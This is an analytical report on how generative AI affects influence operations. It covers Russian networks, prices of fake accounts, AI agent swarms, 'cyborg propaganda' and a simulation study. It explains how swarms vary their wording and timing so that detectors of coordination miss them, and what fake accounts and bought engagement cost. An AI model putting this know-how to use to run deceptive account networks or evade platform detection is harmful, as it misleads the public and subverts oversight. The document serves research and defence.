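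The survey has the same unusual baseline. Its "before" articles came from partisan journalists and Russian state media, a higher standard than a troll factory's clumsy posts, so it is notable that a 2023 model came close to them. But a survey of this size can miss a small loss of persuasiveness, and ten articles from each period is a small sample of a site that published thousands. Most of the articles also came from the padding, so the survey provides little evidence about whether AI could have written a good story about yachts.

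*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency, with a staff of 400, published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height during the 2016 US election. DCWeekly, a single website, averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months, or two thirds of that rate. The comparison favours DCWeekly, because the agency's staff also made memes and kept up fake personas, while DCWeekly reworked other people's journalism.

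### Counts from other Russian operations

Within months of the BBC's report, near-identical news sites appeared under the names of other American cities. Recorded Future (2024) calls the network behind them CopyCop. The reported owner of DCWeekly is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Russia and denies that the new sites were part of a Russian influence operation. Microsoft calls an overlapping operation Storm-1516, and Recorded Future now treats the two as one network. Counts of CopyCop's websites and Storm-1516's stories therefore cover different parts of the same network, which included DCWeekly early on.

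Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, is a separate Russian campaign. Its operators make fake news reports under the logos of real broadcasters, then email journalists and fact-checkers asking them to check the fakes. The Finnish software company CheckFirst has tracked the campaign since 2024, when it published *Operation Overload*, the first in a series of reports. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, also provides counts. Its report *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) compares both operations across years.

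| Operation | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Overload | Emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers | Over 200, reported in 2024 | Over 700 since September 2024 |
| Operation Overload | Videos about France and Germany | 45 in all of 2025 | 57 in the first two months of 2026 |
| CopyCop | New websites | 120 over three days in May 2024 | About 300 from January to September 2025 |
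| Storm-1516 | False claims about France and Germany | 12 in 2024 | 30 in 2025 |
| Storm-1516 | False claims about the US | 11 in 2024 | 1 in 2025 |

Almost every figure in the table rises, but none compares a period before AI with a period after it, because all these operators were already using AI by 2024. Other explanations for the growth include elections, bigger budgets and more experienced researchers.

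Operation Overload's videos about France and Germany increased the most, to about eight times the 2025 rate. France held municipal elections in March 2026, which may explain part of the increase. The emails more than tripled, but the reports may cover periods of different length, and sending an email doesn't require generative AI. CheckFirst also counted nearly 600 unique pieces of false content since September 2024, some of it AI-generated and some deceptively edited. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, counted at least 135 pieces on X alone in the first quarter of 2025.

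Some of Storm-1516's growth came from a change of target. Claims about France and Germany rose by 150 per cent, while claims about the US nearly stopped. Claims about the three countries together rose by about a third, from 23 to 31. That total excludes claims about Ukraine, of which Huet and colleagues counted another 25 in 2025. The Bloomberg investigation, as reported by Meduza, found a sharper rise, with Storm-1516 producing stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and almost daily in late March and early April. Several dozen of the stories concerned Hungary, which was about to vote.

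Even so, the number of separate stories is small. Bloomberg found just over 190 since August 2023, or about six a month. In 2025 NewsGuard traced 24 false claims about the war to Storm-1516, compared with 15 to Russia's official outlets, RT and Sputnik, combined. A few imaginative people could invent that many stories without a model.

Videos may be different. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for the network in the first quarter of 2026. Even at one new story a day, that would mean about eleven videos for each story, which fits the idea that AI makes it easier to produce new versions of a story than to come up with new stories. However, the magazine may have merged two separate counts. It says that over 40 per cent of the narratives in these videos were aimed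 at Ukraine and a third at elections, and Meduza gives the same proportions for Bloomberg's 190 stories.

Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, reports that the company identified more than 200 AI-generated items from state adversaries in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 and over ten times as many as in July 2023. This is good evidence that states use AI more, but we can't tell from it whether they publish more. The count would rise without any increase in output if propagandists replaced stolen photographs with generated ones, or if Microsoft got better at detecting AI content.

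AI also still doesn't appear in most of the incidents that European officials record. The European Union's diplomatic service logged 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and 27 per cent of those it analysed involved AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia scales up disinformation operations with AI, new report shows*. Much of the rest presumably consisted of shallow fakes, ordinary misleading posts and AI text that nobody recognised.

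### Slop or sophistication?

Graphika and Two Six Technologies, which both analyse influence operations, disagree about what AI has done to quality. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine operations and concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production while quality stayed low. It found bad grammar, watermarked profile pictures and news presenters whose lips didn't match their words. One Chinese network, which Graphika named Falsos Amigos, republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN through 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that hid where the articles came from. Some of the pictures still had the CGTN logo.

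Two Six Technologies found in *More Sophistication, Less Slop* that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Their posts didn't get longer, and the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company thinks that operators are using AI to improve quality instead. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. A typical pro-Russian account now posts in six languages, up from two. More of these accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person would while sleeping.

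Part of the disagreement is about what "quality" means. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged individual videos, articles and cartoons, many of which are obviously bad, while Two Six Technologies measured how accounts behave. An account can post at the hours a person would, write in six languages and still share an ugly cartoon. For example, the Two Six article includes a crude AI drawing mocking Ukraine.

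The studies do disagree about volume, and Two Six Technologies has the better evidence because it applied one method to three years of data. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy give some large totals, such as 4,500 video essays from a network of at least 30 YouTube channels, but no earlier totals to compare them with. They also chose operations that researchers had already exposed. A network that leaves a broadcaster's logo on its stolen pictures is easier to expose than a careful one, so a collection of exposed networks will contain a disproportionate amount of slop.

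Two Six Technologies used machine learning and human judgement to find propaganda accounts. On average, 86 per cent of the accounts its models flagged were correctly identified, and the models caught 83 per cent of those they should have caught. Those figures are respectable, but they can only be measured on accounts whose status the researchers already knew, so they would not reflect any accounts that have become good enough to fool everybody. The company also left out accounts that exist to push one story and accounts that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. An operator with a cheap supply of AI text might well use it to fill those kinds of account.

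The halving may also reflect a move to other platforms. Two Six Technologies looked only at X, while CheckFirst found Operation Overload spreading to Bluesky and TikTok. Two Six Technologies also infers the role of AI without measuring it. It says accounts are "probably" using AI to translate, and its count of images includes ordinary photographs.

Storm-1516's change in tactics fits the Two Six account better. According to Huet and colleagues, until mid-2025 it published its claims on AI-written sites that resembled local newspapers but did not copy any real one. Since July 2025 it has repeatedly copied the names and logos of real outlets and put real journalists' names on the articles. A convincing copy of one trusted newspaper may be more useful to the operators than another hundred unfamiliar sites.

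All these companies gain when clients think the threat is serious and hard to see. Graphika ends its report with an advertisement for its services, Two Six Technologies invites readers to contact it for its full findings, and Recorded Future recommends its own product for following CopyCop. This is a reason to be careful with the Two Six conclusion, since accounts that behave like people are harder to find without a specialist. It also makes Graphika's conclusion slightly more credible, because a company that sells detection has little to gain from calling the fakes laughable and easy to identify.

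### The people still on the payroll

*How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) makes the strongest claim about labour, which is that Russia no longer needs a troll factory because most of its bots are now chatbots programmed with Kremlin narratives. This may be true of routine comments, but it is less true of the stories those comments spread.

Recorded Future examined 35 of CopyCop's websites aimed at Americans and found that 29 had only republished news rewritten by a language model. The other six had carried the network's own fabrications or appeared on social media. Recorded Future thinks people prepare those fabrications, most likely at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, with some help from Dougan. The AI articles serve mainly to make a site look established until the operators need it. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that social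 media users had shared almost none of the new AI-written material.

The filler articles get so little supervision that mistakes stay online. One article on a CopyCop site consisted of a model's response that the text it had been given was unclear and more context was needed. Recorded Future suspects that the network's "uncensored" models cause such mistakes, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions.

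Storm-1516's videos mix real and AI-generated footage. The operation began in 2023 with real people posing as whistleblowers, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) describes a shift to AI-generated personas and deepfakes. But The Ukrainian Week reports that Storm-1516 still films most of its supposed witnesses in St Petersburg and generates only some of the faces. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* describes montages in which Russian sources combine real clips of soldiers raising flags with altered ones. The institute found at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos between June and August 2026.

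The commercial network that Tani investigated is a clearer example of people and AI sharing the work, and it has no known link to a state. Its owner, Caleb Chan, runs a company called Virelox, which posts political videos on YouTube to earn advertising money. The presenters are freelancers. One, "William", is an actor who has also advertised joint cream and a meat thermometer. He told Tani that he did not know who was paying him, only that the work came through a broker called Casgains, which is another of Chan's companies. One casting notice offered $26 a video, and another set a 24-hour deadline for each video.

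The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is circumstantial but fairly strong. Seven accounts used the same line about "the part that should stop you cold", and five told viewers that some sum was "not a rounding error". Detection software rated the descriptions under one channel's videos as entirely AI-generated. Chan has boasted online of using AI heavily to start two channels a day. In a statement to Tani, Chan said the company had a team of over 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts, and used no deepfake avatars or AI presenters.

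Price may be part of the reason the network pays actors instead of generating them with software. At $0.10 a second, a common rate for Google's video models, $26 buys four minutes and twenty seconds of generated footage. A freelancer with a camera is therefore competitive for a long monologue, although a simple talking avatar would probably cost less than fully generated video. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, suggest that real faces also help the network's videos avoid YouTube's labels for AI content.

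Using actors also keeps some of the old limit on output. Chan has claimed to have more than 500 "ghost creators" and to release 2,500 videos a week, or about five per performer. Those figures come from advertising to clients and cover promotional videos for businesses as well as political ones. If they are roughly right, the network needs few writers because of AI, but it still needs more performers to make more videos. Judging by the casting notices, performers are not hard to find.

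## How could networks of automated accounts mass-produce and spread fakes?

An operator who has made a thousand clips needs accounts to post them from. Chan's company has its own YouTube channels, but a covert operator needs many fake accounts, because platforms keep closing them and because a claim looks more believable when it seems to come from many people.

### From a repeated script to an AI swarm

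In most social botnets, one account posts something and the rest repeat it, like it or link to it until the platform's ranking software treats it as popular. Bot Blocker, a group of activists who hunt bots, has watched Operation Overload do this in two ways, which Biro describes in *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova’s elections*. Sometimes one bot posts a fake clip and another puts links to it under posts by major news outlets. At other times one account uploads the clip and dozens of others repost it.

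*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI swarms as a possible successor to earlier networks of automated accounts. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks, such as logging in and posting, without instructions for each step. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adjust to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

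Bateman describes a scenario in which a botnet spreads rumours about a bank. An older botnet would post the same sentence from 500 accounts. In a swarm, one account might complain about a delayed withdrawal, and another might ask whether anybody else had the same trouble. The first account would also remember a conversation it had with someone last month. Schroeder and colleagues call the intended result synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people agree.

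Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) connected text, image and video generators to commercial posting software for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO centre in Riga (which also published Hwang's primer). After the initial setup, the system wrote posts, illustrated them and published them from fake accounts on seven platforms without human intervention. It automated the work of Musser's writer and reviewer, but it stopped after publishing each post and logging the result, and did not hold conversations with other users.

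### Which swarm capabilities exist so far

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science*, list five capabilities that matter for influence operations. They say that agents have some of these now and may gain others, such as continuous testing, later. Several have appeared in real operations, at least in part.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, fill them with false posts and coordinate their messages. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of most of that investigation, identifies the sources as US officials and security researchers, who called the campaigns crude. The agents ran on open Chinese models, so no company could shut them down.

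One of the Israeli networks belonged to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek told the New York Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had little success. Sellek called this defensive research and denied that the firm runs influence campaigns. A US official, however, said the agents had created thousands of accounts. If Sellek is right, the agents did not obtain their own accounts, and the network was less automated than the headlines suggested.

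Schroeder and colleagues also imagine future agents that need no central command and develop their own norms and division of labour. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expected people to keep steering swarms in the near term. Two Six Technologies found that the Russian and Chinese accounts it follows on X were mostly old ones that operators had repurposed. It thinks operators either lack the skill to have agents create accounts or cannot get past X's defences.

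Infiltration means joining a community and winning followers there with tailored appeals. Iranian operators have done a modest version of it. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts in August 2026. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports that the accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them on Instagram. That is a large following for so few accounts, although some of the followers may have been fake too. This appears to be the Iranian campaign in the Times investigation, whose sources found it especially worrying because the accounts tagged journalists and politicians. It was still much less advanced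 than the software Schroeder and colleagues describe, which maps a whole social network, finds the vulnerable communities and decides how to approach each one.

The evidence for human-like variety is stronger, though operators use it unevenly. For the NATO study, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared bots from 2018 to 2023 with bots from 2024 and 2025. The older bots repeated themselves and interacted mainly with one another. The newer ones post less, vary their wording, and comment under posts by journalists and influencers who already have an audience. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the incursion online and judged 22 per cent, or about 800, to be fake. Many of these deflected blame from Russia in several languages and styles. Only Cyabra's own analysts checked these judgements, and the company,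 like Two Six Technologies, gains if clients think fakes are hard to spot.

Continuous testing is the capability with the least evidence. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of small A/B tests, in which an operator shows two versions of a message to different people and keeps the more successful one. In August 2026 Meta described AI systems that can adapt content with little human intervention, which is a much weaker capability than running millions of tests.

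Testing also needs views from real people, which software cannot speed up. Suppose 2 per cent of viewers like one version of a reply and 3 per cent like the other. To tell them apart at the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), an operator needs about 3,800 views of each version. A million such tests would take 7.6 billion views. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* describes a network of more than 1,360 fake accounts on X, active for ten months, with 4.7 million views in total. That is enough for about 600 tests. Larger differences need fewer views. An operator could also test messages on simulated readers, but would then learn what appeals to a model rather than to people.

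The remaining capability is permanence. Unlike a human troll working shifts, an agent can stay active in a community for years, and Schroeder and colleagues expect this to gradually shift the community's language and identity. The field evidence so far covers only months. The pro-Trump network on X kept going well outside the election season. Another Iranian network, which Meta described in March 2026, mixed politics with general news to build what looked like grassroots media brands, according to The Record (2026). Meta's David Agranovich said that such operations often try to build credibility first. Operators need accounts that last long enough to do this, so permanence depends on what accounts cost and how quickly platforms remove them.

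### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text users a code that they must enter to open an account, which is meant to show that a person is registering. Companies get round this with SIM farms, banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes, and openly sell the verifications. Researchers at Cambridge track the prices of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. They identified 17 vendors and take prices from four of the ten busiest at any one time. Their paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, analyses the data for the year to July 2025.

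The prices below are averages from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| By platform, worldwide | Price | By country, all platforms | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
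| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. These prices give Japanese voters only limited protection, because an account registered cheaply in Russia can post on Facebook about any country's election, and few readers will notice where it came from. But Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, which reveals the country, so an operator on those apps needs local numbers.

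Prices before elections fit this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They think influence operations drove up demand, but they did not see who was buying. Anton Dek, one of the researchers, points out that state operators often have their own infrastructure. The index therefore shows what a private buyer would pay, and a government may pay more or less.

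The listed price is for an attempt to verify an account, which may fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. A buyer who also paid for failures would spend nearly five times the listed price per working account at the worse provider. If Sellek's figures are right, IntelEye did worse still, with one working account in ten, which multiplies the price per working account by ten.

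### What removal adds to the price

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how long such accounts last. Between September and November 2025 they created 126 posts on non-political subjects, then paid ten commercial sellers to make them look popular. The sellers delivered about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views, and the researchers traced these and a batch of purchased followers to 30,011 fake accounts. The cost is slightly uncertain, because they give €252 as the price of both this test and a separate one on advertisements. Latvia's financial intelligence unit, which helped with the study, counted ten payments worth about $230 in total.

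On average, the sellers delivered 76.5 per cent of an order within 72 hours, down from about 96 per cent in 2024. The researchers take slower delivery as a sign that platforms are resisting. Five weeks after the purchase, the platforms had removed 50.4 per cent of the accounts, compared with 13 per cent in 2024. This average gives each of the seven platforms equal weight. Without VKontakte, a Russian social network that removed 96 per cent, it falls to 43 per cent.

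Removal raises an operator's costs in a predictable way. If a platform removes a share r of accounts, the operator has to buy 1/(1 − r) accounts to keep one:

cost per surviving account = price / (1 − r)

The table applies this to the Cambridge prices and to the prices Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found for finished accounts. It uses Cambridge's price for Meta as the Facebook price.

| Platform | Removed after five weeks | Cambridge price, then cost per survivor | NATO study's price, then cost per survivor |
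|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 4% | $0.11, $0.11 | 7.2 cents, 7.5 cents |
| Instagram | 22% | $0.10, $0.13 | 0.8 cents, 1.0 cent |
| Facebook | 39% | $0.08, $0.13 | 8.6 cents, 14 cents |
| YouTube | 55% | – | 6.7 cents, 15 cents |
| Bluesky | 55% | – | 11.6 cents, 26 cents |
| X | 82% | $0.10, $0.56 | 1.3 cents, 7.2 cents |
| VKontakte | 96% | – | 71.5 cents, €17.88 |

(The NATO study's prices are in euro cents.)

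Using the NATO study's own prices and removal rates, a surviving account costs about the same on X as on TikTok, because X accounts were so cheap to begin with. The Cambridge prices make it five times as expensive on X, but they are a worse match for the removal rates. They cover the text-message verification needed to open an account, while the removal rates are for working accounts that sellers were using to deliver engagement in bulk. Accounts that behave less conspicuously may last longer.

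The formula also shows that each additional percentage point of removal raises costs more when the removal rate is already high. Raising removal from 4 to 39 per cent increases the cost of a survivor by about 57 per cent, while raising it from 82 to 96 per cent makes it four and a half times as high. Even so, the sums are small for most purposes. If an account on X costs $0.56 and posts 50 times before it disappears, it adds about a cent to the cost of each post, while Lakhani estimated that making a clip costs $1 to $3.

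Removal after five weeks hardly matters for a one-day burst of likes. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts, yet 70 per cent of the engagement they delivered was still visible after four weeks. The share still visible was 43 per cent on X, 56 per cent on YouTube and 100 per cent on Bluesky. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok, 68 and 83 per cent.

Removal matters far more to an operator who wants many long-lived personas. If X kept removing accounts at the pace of those five weeks, about one in 7,500 would last six months, compared with four in five on TikTok. Removals would probably slow, since detectors catch the crudest accounts early. Still, losing a persona with months of conversations behind it costs an operator much more than a few cents, and the formula leaves that out.

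### Networks that investigators have found

Before Moldova's parliamentary election in 2025, journalists at Context.ro built software that takes a known propaganda clip or hashtag and searches TikTok for similar material. They gave it hashtags from a network of 215 accounts that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had exposed. The software found 128 TikTok accounts with over 6,000 clips in two months. About 2,000 of the clips contained disinformation or inflammatory claims, such as that the authorities would cancel the election. In one, the medieval prince Stephen the Great kills a bird that has the face of Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

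That is about 47 clips per account, or less than one a day, so the volume came from the number of accounts. Biro says in one place that all 128 post almost nothing but AI-generated video, but in another that "dozens" do. The accounts also supported one another with comments. One had posted 140 in recent weeks, 69 of them under the videos of two other accounts, both of which published AI videos. Biro could not establish whether the network belonged to Operation Overload.

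The AI-generated Trump supporters whose clips Lakhani priced belonged to a larger network. Tiffany Hsu of the New York Times reported that the newspaper had found at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing these videos since January 2026. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the company Alethea found nine on YouTube. Some posts had more than 500,000 views, and Trump reposted material from at least one account. The experts Hsu consulted could not say whether a hired content farm, a foreign operation or someone's experiment was behind the accounts.

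Neither network clearly meets Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. The videos had AI-generated faces and voices, but much of the accounts' behaviour resembled that of an older botnet. Several clusters of the Trump accounts shared the same characters, sentences and sound effects, and some accounts followed one another. The Iranian personas, with their separate jobs and home towns, come closer to the definition, but there were only 35 of them.

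A large botnet is often a business that sells likes to anyone, including propagandists, so its size can overstate how many of its accounts spread propaganda. X found a Chinese farm of 200,000 bot accounts, 200 of which had posted content against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the 30,011 accounts they studied mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, although political material has increased each year and praise for China's armed forces rose sharply in 2025.

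### Real people who post machine-written text

An operator can avoid fake accounts by recruiting real supporters. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser writes one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A language model then uses the system's data on each supporter, including past posts, writing style and background, to write each of them a different message. Supporters receive their messages in an app and publish them with a couple of taps.

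Kunst and colleagues classify campaigns by whose identity is on the account and what produces the text. With AI swarms added, their scheme looks like this:

| | People write the posts | Software produces the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake identities | Troll farm | Botnet, AI swarm |
| Real identities | Grassroots campaign | Cyborg propaganda |

The people who post cyborg propaganda are who they claim to be. The propaganda deceives readers about whether hundreds of similar opinions arose independently. Campaigns have always given supporters placards and telephone scripts, but anyone who sees a crowd with identical placards can tell that somebody organised it.

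The best evidence that tools exist to supply real people with generated posts is LogiVote, a commercial product that writes a unique comment for each user to post from their own account. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting that confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. An older Israeli platform, Act.IL, organised volunteers to amplify political messages until 2022. Kunst and colleagues also rely on leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, whose "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, profiles political targets and generates content for them. These documents are weaker evidence because none of those functions requires a real citizen to post anything. The paper, which Kunst and colleagues describe as a conceptual contribution, shows that such tools are on sale but not how many people use them.

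In cyborg propaganda, unlike in a botnet, the accounts are free and a platform has little reason to remove them, so r in the formula is close to zero. But the organiser has to find a person for each account and keep that person interested. Kunst and colleagues expect organisers to turn posting into a game, pay for it, or ask supporters for data on friends and neighbours who might join. Human labour therefore limits this method again, through recruitment. An unpopular cause can buy 10,000 fake accounts much more easily than it can find 10,000 volunteers.

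Some people would defend the practice, and Kunst and colleagues take their argument seriously. Wealthy interests already pay for professional messaging, and an app that helps ordinary people write well and act together could give them some of the same power, much as a trade union does. The defence is strongest when supporters know who wrote the text, agree with it and can change it, and when readers can also find out who wrote it.

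### What a simulated swarm can show

Releasing a full swarm on a real platform to measure its effect would be irresponsible, so Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated platform in *IO Factory*. Schroeder, Cha and Kunst helped write this paper, the *Science* article and the paper on cyborg propaganda, so the three works share many assumptions.

The simulation has three kinds of actor, all of which use a language model. "Civilians" are simulated users with a persona and a place in a network of followers. "Operators" are the propagandist's accounts. A hidden "manager" reads summaries of the campaign's progress and instructs the operators, but cannot post. The campaign moves through ten phases, including studying the population, writing narratives, posting, amplifying and adapting.

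Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for beliefs such as trust in Russia. When a civilian comes across a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rates it, and a fixed rule changes the score by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that civilian, and r shrinks when the civilian has seen the post before. λ is an update rate that the researchers set for each belief, d is the direction the post pushes the belief, and γ is the judge's confidence. With invented values of p = 0.5, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.1, d = 1 and γ = 0.8, one post moves the civilian's belief by 0.02 points.

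Civilians also influence one another, so their scores would drift even without propaganda. Olejnik and colleagues therefore compared each campaign with a baseline run that had the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. They define a campaign's "directional lift" as the average change in the campaign run minus the average change in the baseline, with the sign reversed when the campaign aims to lower a score.

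The researchers ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two designs. Every run had 10,000 simulated civilians, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 simulated operators. The campaign to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects increased each by 0.13 points. The campaign to lower trust in public institutions reduced it by 0.34 points. All three results were statistically significant. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that many agents.

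Olejnik and colleagues state repeatedly that these results are not estimates of persuasion. The rule makes exposure change beliefs, and the size of the lift depends on λ, a number the researchers chose. In the example above, doubling λ doubles the effect of the post. The p-values show only that the simulator gave consistent results across the 13 pairs. The judge is a language model that nobody has checked against human readers, and in these runs the same model, Gemma 4 31B, also played the civilians and operators. The proportions are also unusual, since one account in eleven belonged to the campaign and about half of the civilians had some contact with it, whereas Meta removed 35 Iranian accounts from platforms with billions of users.

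The simulation is more useful as a way of keeping records, because Olejnik and colleagues log separately whether an operator wrote a post, whether it became visible, whether a civilian came across it and whether the score then moved. Investigators of real campaigns can rarely establish more than the first of these. In the campaign for Russia and insects, only about three in ten of the exposures that the system processed changed a score, compared with nine in ten in the campaign against public institutions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest also using simulations to test whether detectors catch swarms released on a copy of a platform.

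### How investigators detect coordination, and what weakens detection

A single well-written post contains no evidence of a campaign, so detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. If two strangers each post once a day at a random minute, the chance that they pick the same minute is 1 in 1,440 on any one day and about 1 in 3 billion on three days in a row. Real people sleep at similar hours and react to the same news, so such matches are more likely than this. But software that compares links, wording, images and timing across thousands of accounts can still find groups that chance would not produce.

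Several patterns exposed the networks above. The Trump avatars repeated captions. In the pro-Trump network on X, about 80 per cent of the accounts dated from September and October 2024, and a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, faster than any person can type. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously monitor timing, relationships between accounts and whole conversations, instead of examining one campaign at a time.

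Generative AI makes it harder to detect fake accounts by their similarity. Agents can write a different message for every account, so a search for copied text finds nothing. The newer bots Cyabra describes attach themselves to real users, while older ones formed a dense cluster that stood out on a map of the network. When a campaign spreads over several platforms, each company sees only part of the pattern. Outside researchers may see even less, because platforms restrict access to their data.

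Fake networks are harder to identify because some coordination is innocent. Genuine protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate them. Cyborg propaganda is even closer to genuine activity because each account belongs to a real citizen. Kunst and colleagues point out that Meta's rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which once covered people and organisations in general, now focus on "adversarial threat actors", so a domestic campaign that uses willing supporters may not break any rule.

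Fake accounts are also rare compared with genuine ones, so even a detector with a low error rate can flag more genuine accounts than fakes. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine accounts. It would flag 90,000 fakes and 999,000 genuine accounts. To cut the number of wrongly flagged accounts to about 10,000, the platform would need an error rate of 0.01 per cent, but a stricter threshold usually lets more fakes through.

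Platforms already make such mistakes. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Meta restricted accounts of the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, a Florida Senate candidate and the No Kings coalition, and blamed errors in its systems. Whatever set off those systems, a stricter detector of coordination would risk more cases like these, because people in a political campaign post similar things at the same time.

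Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate some fake accounts, since these inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want regulators to require continuous monitoring and public audits, but they warn that a government could use such powers selectively against platforms it dislikes. Reports from users don't seem to be enough to get fake accounts removed. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of them, no platform removed more than a quarter within five days, and X removed 2.5 per cent.

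Investigators can also trace phone numbers and payments, which don't depend on how human the posts sound. The Cambridge researchers regard SIM cards as a choke point, and in April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Payments are harder to trace. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably link only four of the ten cryptocurrency payments in the NATO study to a seller. The other six went into pooled wallets, where they mixed with other customers' funds.

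## Does more content reach more real people?

An operator with a thousand clips and a thousand accounts can publish all day without anyone watching. Reach is the number of real people who see an item, but platforms display view counts. The two numbers can differ widely, as they did for the fake celebrity videos whose view counts Russian bots inflated before the 2026 midterms.

### Recorded views and real viewers

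The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of these videos. The Insider learned of them from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts on X carried two clips each, all with CNN's logo. Actors including Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd and Sarah Jessica Parker seemed to say that they had learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that they could no longer vote for them. Every clip ended with a request to share it. Antibot4Navalny traced the accounts to Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload.

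The only figures for these posts are second-hand. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, the news site Moneycontrol reported that views jumped to 200,000 in the first hour and then levelled off, and Mother Jones estimated that such a post had probably reached only a few thousand users. If both are right, real people account for about 2 per cent of the count. The levelling off also suggests bots, because posts that people share usually gain views over many hours as followers see them, while many bots can view a post at once.

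A big number can still help the operator. It may lead a passing reader to take a clip seriously, cause a platform's ranking software to show the clip to more people, or impress whoever is paying for the campaign.

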